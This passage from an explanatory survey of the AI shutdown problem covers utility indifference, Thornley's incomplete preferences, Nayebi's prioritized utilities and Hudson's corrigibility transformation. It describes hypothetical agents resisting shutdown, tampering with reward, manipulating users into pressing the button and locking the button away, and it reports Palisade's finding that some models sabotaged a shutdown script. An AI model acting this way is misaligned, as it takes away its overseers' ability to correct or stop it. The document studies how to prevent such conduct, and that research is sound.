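| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

In the top row, the courier is going to Northland. A bet on Southland is then worth more, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers the second row. Sending that bet to Southland saves the fee whoever wins, so by weak indifference the agent prefers the third row. With the courier going to Southland, a bet on Northland is worth more, so the agent prefers the fourth row. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee, so the agent prefers the top row to the fourth, and its preferences form a circle. A similar case exists for any utility function that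 gives at least two outcomes different values.

Every probability here is 0.1 or 0.9, so the conflict does not come from dividing by zero, and trembles cannot remove it. One commenter suggested tossing a coin between the two options worth 0.8, which leaves the war at even odds. But the conditions compare options in pairs, so adding a fifth option does not remove the cycle among the other four.

Zero probabilities create a loophole in weak indifference. If an action makes a press impossible, its expected utility given a press is undefined, so the condition does not apply. An agent could therefore satisfy the condition and still give up resources to prevent a press, as long as it prevented the press with certainty.

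The 2015 correction term satisfies weak indifference, so it must violate sane pure bets. In the post's example, the agent accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, no matter how likely a press is. Armstrong's agent with the blocked wire makes the same kind of bet on the wire. With Holtman's term, the agent weighs bets at their real odds, so the term violates weak indifference instead. In the courier's case, an agent with that term would take one of the options worth 0.8 and pay the fee.

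Some readers thought the conditions were wrong. One imagined an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that works faster and makes everyone love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so an agent that follows sane pure bets prefers the virus. The condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on how the agent brought that about. The post's author did not insist on either condition, and advised looking for designs that violate one of them in a limited and predictable way.

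### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the time until shutdown. In Thornley's design, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. *The Shutdown Problem* sets out the idea, and *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests it on simple agents.

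They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Suppose an agent always chooses a long trajectory that earns $5 over a long one that earns $4, but picks at random between either of these and a short one that earns $3. This differs from ordinary indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the short trajectory and each long one would also have to be indifferent between the two long ones. No utility function can represent these preferences, so theorems about utility maximisers do not apply to the agent.

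To train such an agent, the researchers have it play many short episodes in the same environment, grouped into a series. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at the current length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so each time the agent chooses a length reduces the reward for choosing it again. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short length ten times in a row would receive 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.69 times for switching to the long one.

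The agent cannot tell which episode it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible at that length.

In the main experiment, an episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach the most valuable coin, worth 3, only by pressing the button. Ten agents trained on the ordinary reward pressed it almost every time, and ten trained on the new reward pressed it about half the time. On a measure of how random the choice of length was, in bits with a maximum of 1, the ordinary agents scored 0.20, which corresponds to choosing the short length about 3% of the time, and the new agents scored 0.99. The ordinary agents collected 94% of the value available at the length they chose, and the new agents collected 90%.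 Both groups took about equally long to train. The new agents' choice of length was also close to fully random in eight other small environments.

The method does not need the exact value of m. When the researchers left out the division by m and made one coin between a tenth and ten times as valuable as the other, the agents still scored above 0.5 bits. But an agent can score 0.5 bits while choosing one length 89% of the time.

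Training became unstable when λ was small and the series were long. With λ = 0.5, choosing a length that the agent had ignored for 100 episodes would multiply the usual reward by 2⁵⁰, much like dividing a score by a tiny probability. The researchers capped rewards at 5 when they tested such settings. They also had the agents explore at random to keep them from settling on one length.

### Choosing between lotteries

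Outside such small environments, an agent usually chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories, because it can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down. Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent trained in this way will follow a rule they call neutrality. Under this rule, if two lotteries give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths, and one is at least as good given every length and better given at least one, the agent chooses that lottery, whatever the probabilities of the lengths are.

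They compare this to an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. Someone with no preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If it does, allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting for every length of time the agent might run before shutdown, and better for some, so a neutral agent never resists.

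When the agent can run for only two possible lengths of time, neutrality is the weak indifference condition applied to the timing of shutdown, so the agent must give up sane pure bets. Suppose early shutdown has a probability of one in a billion, and a plan gains 1,000 if the agent keeps running but loses 0.01 if it shuts down early. Neutrality does not require the agent to choose this plan over doing nothing, because the plan is worse given early shutdown. Another rule has to settle such cases, and a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 LessWrong post, observed that only some of the possible rules keep the agent willing to shut down.

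The experiments show that the reward produces random choices between lengths, but they do not test neutrality. The agents were lookup tables, a separate one for each environment, and their actions determined the length with certainty. The results therefore do not show whether such an agent would refuse to give anything up for a lower chance of shutdown.

### When an action rules out a length

If an action makes some length impossible, the expected utility given that length is 0/0. Neutrality does not apply, because the action does not allow the same lengths as the alternatives. Thornley and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that the agent then has no preference and chooses at random.

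The proof uses a circle of options, like the one in the courier example. Each cell below gives the money earned and the trajectory length. The three states are equally likely.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
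| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A earns more than B in two states, and in the third their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. B compares with C in the same way, as does C with D, D with E, E with F, and F with A. If the agent treated this as a reason to prefer the first option in each pair, its preferences would form a cycle. It can therefore have no preference within any of these pairs, even though preferring A to B might seem reasonable.

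Suppose that allowing shutdown leads to the short length with probability 0.99 and the long one with probability 0.01, and that resisting reverses these probabilities. Resisting uses resources, so a neutral agent allows the shutdown. But if resisting would make early shutdown impossible, the agent has no preference between allowing and resisting, and it sometimes resists, however many resources that uses.

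Thornley and colleagues reply that a competent agent would never give a trajectory length probability zero. If it did, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might accept a bet that loses $1 million if that length occurs and gains nothing otherwise. This resembles the defence of the ratio formula that Hájek rejected because ordinary learning produces zeros. Zeros produced by learning are less of a problem here, since an agent that has survived the first step rules out a one-step trajectory for all its options. The problem arises only if the agent rules out a length for one action but not for others, for instance because it plans with a simplified model or because a tiny probability underflows to zero.

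The training environments are cases of this kind, since pressing the button rules out the short length. The agent learns to choose at random where a length has probability zero, but it should never resist shutdown where that probability is 10⁻²⁰. A trained neural network might not change its behaviour this sharply between the two cases. Thornley and colleagues plan to test agents in environments where the button's effect is uncertain.

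A rule that settles the cases neutrality leaves open can bring the undefined value back. One such rule gives each length a fixed weight, such as one half, and adds up the weighted expected utilities given each length. Suppose allowing shutdown is worth −4 given the short length and 10 given the long one, for a total of 3. Resisting is worth 9 given the long length, but it rules out the short one, so its expected utility given the short length is undefined. If a program replaces that undefined value with zero, resisting scores 4.5 and the agent resists. Adding 10 to every utility should not affect any choice, but allowing now scores 13 and resisting 9.5, so the agent allows shutdown. Thornley and colleagues also replace an undefined value with zero when they measure usefulness, but this is harmless because they multiply it by the length's probability, which is zero.

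### Five utilities in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent a positive reason to leave the shutdown decision to people, rather than trying to make it indifferent. A longer version with the proofs came out in 2025, before the paper appeared at a workshop in 2026.

Nayebi begins with a result about agents that form beliefs about a partly hidden world and maximise a single stream of rewards. The world includes an action that shuts the agent down and gives zero reward from then on, an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophic states that still give a positive reward. According to the proposition, no single reward function makes these agents meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every such world.

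For example, suppose the maximum normal reward is 10 per step, the constant is 21, and each reward counts for 90% of one received a step earlier. Normal operation is worth at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Tampering with the reward is worth at least 0.9 · 21/(1 − 0.9) = 189, so the agent tampers. It also prefers a catastrophe with a reward of 1 to a shutdown with a reward of 0. These failures follow almost directly from the rewards the proposition assumes, so the proposition is more a statement of the problem than evidence about how often real agents would fail.

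Nayebi's own agent plays a version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant proposes an action and a human can stop it. The assistant can wait for approval, act without it, or switch itself off. It may also send the human a message. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts, in order of priority:

1. Deference is +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching off.
2. Switch access is zero or negative, and falls if the assistant changes the chance that the off switch works.
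3. Truthfulness is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is zero or negative, and falls as the assistant's effect on a list of other goals grows, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task utility lies between −B and B.

In a strict ranking, the assistant would consider a lower part only if its options tied on all the higher ones. Finite weights reproduce this order if the smallest loss on a higher part outweighs the largest possible gain on the lower ones. Let w₁ to w₅ be the weights, and let c be the smallest impact on other goals that the guarantee has to catch. Nayebi requires, besides decreasing weights,

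w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B · w₅, w₃ > w₄/2 + B · w₅, and w₄ > (2B/c) · w₅.

With B = 1, c = 0.1 and a task weight of 1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet these conditions. Nayebi proves that an assistant with such weights always waits for approval in the one-round game, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements.

Some parts of the sum help avoid the failures in Nayebi's proposition by rewarding the assistant directly for waiting and for leaving the switch alone. Having several parts is not enough on its own, because the sum is still a single number.

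### Strict ranking and very large penalties

As c shrinks to zero, the weight on caution has to grow without bound, so no finite weights reproduce a strict ranking over impacts of every size. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed amount, or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Rounding up penalises a tiny, harmless impact as much as one equal to the fixed amount, and a threshold allows many small harms to add up.

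Very large weights have their own drawback if the agent cannot be certain of avoiding a violation. The assistant does not know the true state of the world, so a sincere message may be false. An empty message is always true and earns the full +1. With B = 1 and a task weight of 1, a message can add at most 2 to the task utility, while a false one subtracts 2w₃ from the total. If its other effects are the same, the assistant speaks only if the chance of being wrong is below 1/w₃.

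| Smallest impact to catch | Weight on caution | Weight on truthfulness | Highest acceptable chance of a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 22 | 4.5% |
| 0.001 | 2,001 | 2,002 | 0.05% |
| 0.00001 | 200,001 | 200,002 | 0.0005% |

Under a strict ranking, the assistant would speak only if it was certain. Almost every useful statement about the world could be wrong, so it would say almost nothing.

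The same happens with any very large penalty. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 1 billion and the task is worth at most 10. A difference of more than one in 100 million in the chance of a violation then outweighs the whole task. The agent's estimates are unlikely to be that accurate, so errors in them would decide what it does. A strict ranking makes this worse because, as with lexicographic beliefs, the task matters only when the estimates tie exactly. A smaller penalty lets the task matter, but the agent will then accept some risk of a violation for better results.

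Deference largely avoids this problem, since it depends only on the assistant's own move, and the assistant can be sure that it has waited.

### How errors weaken the guarantee

A real assistant would have to learn its utilities and would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most C · e, where e is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned utility, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so C is about 11. The bound is then about 1.1% when e is 0.001, but when e is 0.1 it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

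The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much a reward counts compared with one received a round earlier. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2M · γ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights on the four safety parts, plus B times the task weight. But the conditions on the weights keep the smallest margin below M/5, so γ must be less than 1/11, or about 0.09. The agents in Thornley's main experiment used 0.95. With γ below 0.09, a reward two rounds away would count for less than 1% of its full value, so the agent could hardly plan a long task.

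The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A violation in a later round costs the agent less because of discounting, so a given loss of discounted utility leaves room for a higher probability of late violations. The proof accounts for this by dividing by γ once for each round of delay. At γ = 0.09, the multiplier is:

| Rounds | Multiplier on the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
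| 5 | 16,700 |
| 10 | 2.8 billion |

The bound is therefore useless for ten rounds unless the error is extremely small. With a larger error, the theorem does not rule out violations, but it does not imply that they are likely.

Nayebi also gives a condition under which people benefit overall despite errors. It requires the worst expected task utility in a safe round to be at least B. Read literally, this condition can hold only if every safe round reaches the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

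Nayebi proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that no general method can determine whether an assistant will ever violate the requirements after an attacker changes its program. Nayebi instead proposes checking whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. Test runs alone cannot establish this, because a million runs would miss a violation with a one-in-a-billion chance per run 99.9% of the time.

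### A correction calculated when the button is pressed

Utility indifference came up again in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. The post reproduces MIRI's online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI describes several ways to build an AI that lets people switch it between two goals, and argues that they all fail. According to MIRI, one fix amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button that switches its goal. The AI would then terrify its users into pressing the button after every setback, because it could treat any setback that leads to a press as impossible.

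A commenter replied that a known variant of utility indifference avoids this, and gave an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When she presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from where Bob is and compensates him for the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

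The commenter's claim holds in MIRI's example of a setback. Suppose it is an hour before midnight and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge, but half the time heavy traffic adds 30 minutes. He expects £10 if traffic is heavy and £40 if it isn't, an average of £25. If he could arrange a press whenever traffic was heavy, the 2015 correction term would value his journey at £40, because it counts only the cases without a press. Alice's device starts from the actual traffic, so Bob still gets £10 in heavy traffic and £25 on average, and he gains nothing by linking presses to setbacks.

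This is essentially the corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke, and the commenter accepts that Bob likewise does nothing to prepare for a change of destination. Bob would also block the road to the cathedral if that got him to the bridge slightly sooner, since the device would compensate him for the longer detour. The correction makes him indifferent to the change of goal, but not to the other effects of a press. If a press led the police to clear the road to the bridge, the device would take the shorter journey into account, and Bob would want Alice to press the button.

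None of the replies in the discussion addressed this proposal directly. Another reader pointed to *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which describes an AI made of two subagents that plan as if nothing caused the button's position. Each subagent can veto a plan, so neither will accept a successor that serves only the other's goal. According to that proposal, it is less certain that the pair would never manipulate the button, because bets with outsiders who see the button as an ordinary object might give them a reason to. A critic added that such an AI has no incentive to let people reach the button and might lock it in a vault.

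Other commenters doubted that people can learn much about language models from these puzzles. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script. The researcher Neel Nanda described a follow-up in which the models seemed confused about their instructions, and stopped resisting when told that shutdown took priority over the task. A Palisade employee replied that some models still resisted after explicit instructions, and that models resisted more often when the instructions were moved from the user's message to the developer's.

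### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is about developers changing an AI's goals during training. An AI with a partly learned goal usually has a reason to avoid such changes, just as it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The paper proposes a way to turn any goal that can be made corrigible into one that gives the AI no reason to resist these changes, without making the AI worse at its task.

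The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward, and this prediction determines its reward when it accepts them. Suppose that, measured by its present goal, it expects 10 if it keeps that goal and 4 if it accepts a change. Ordinarily, it would give up almost 6 to prevent the change. If it also gets 10 for accepting, any real attempt to prevent the update can only reduce its reward. The method elicits these predictions myopically, so the AI should not distort them to influence what happens later.

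This reward, like a correction term, depends on a case that the design is meant to make rare. If the AI always accepted updates, nobody would observe what happens when it prevents one, so its predictions for that case could not be checked. Decision markets have the same problem with actions that nobody takes. Developers could keep the predictions accurate by occasionally withholding an update and scoring the predictions against the result, provided that withholding an update has the same effect as the AI preventing one without giving anything up.
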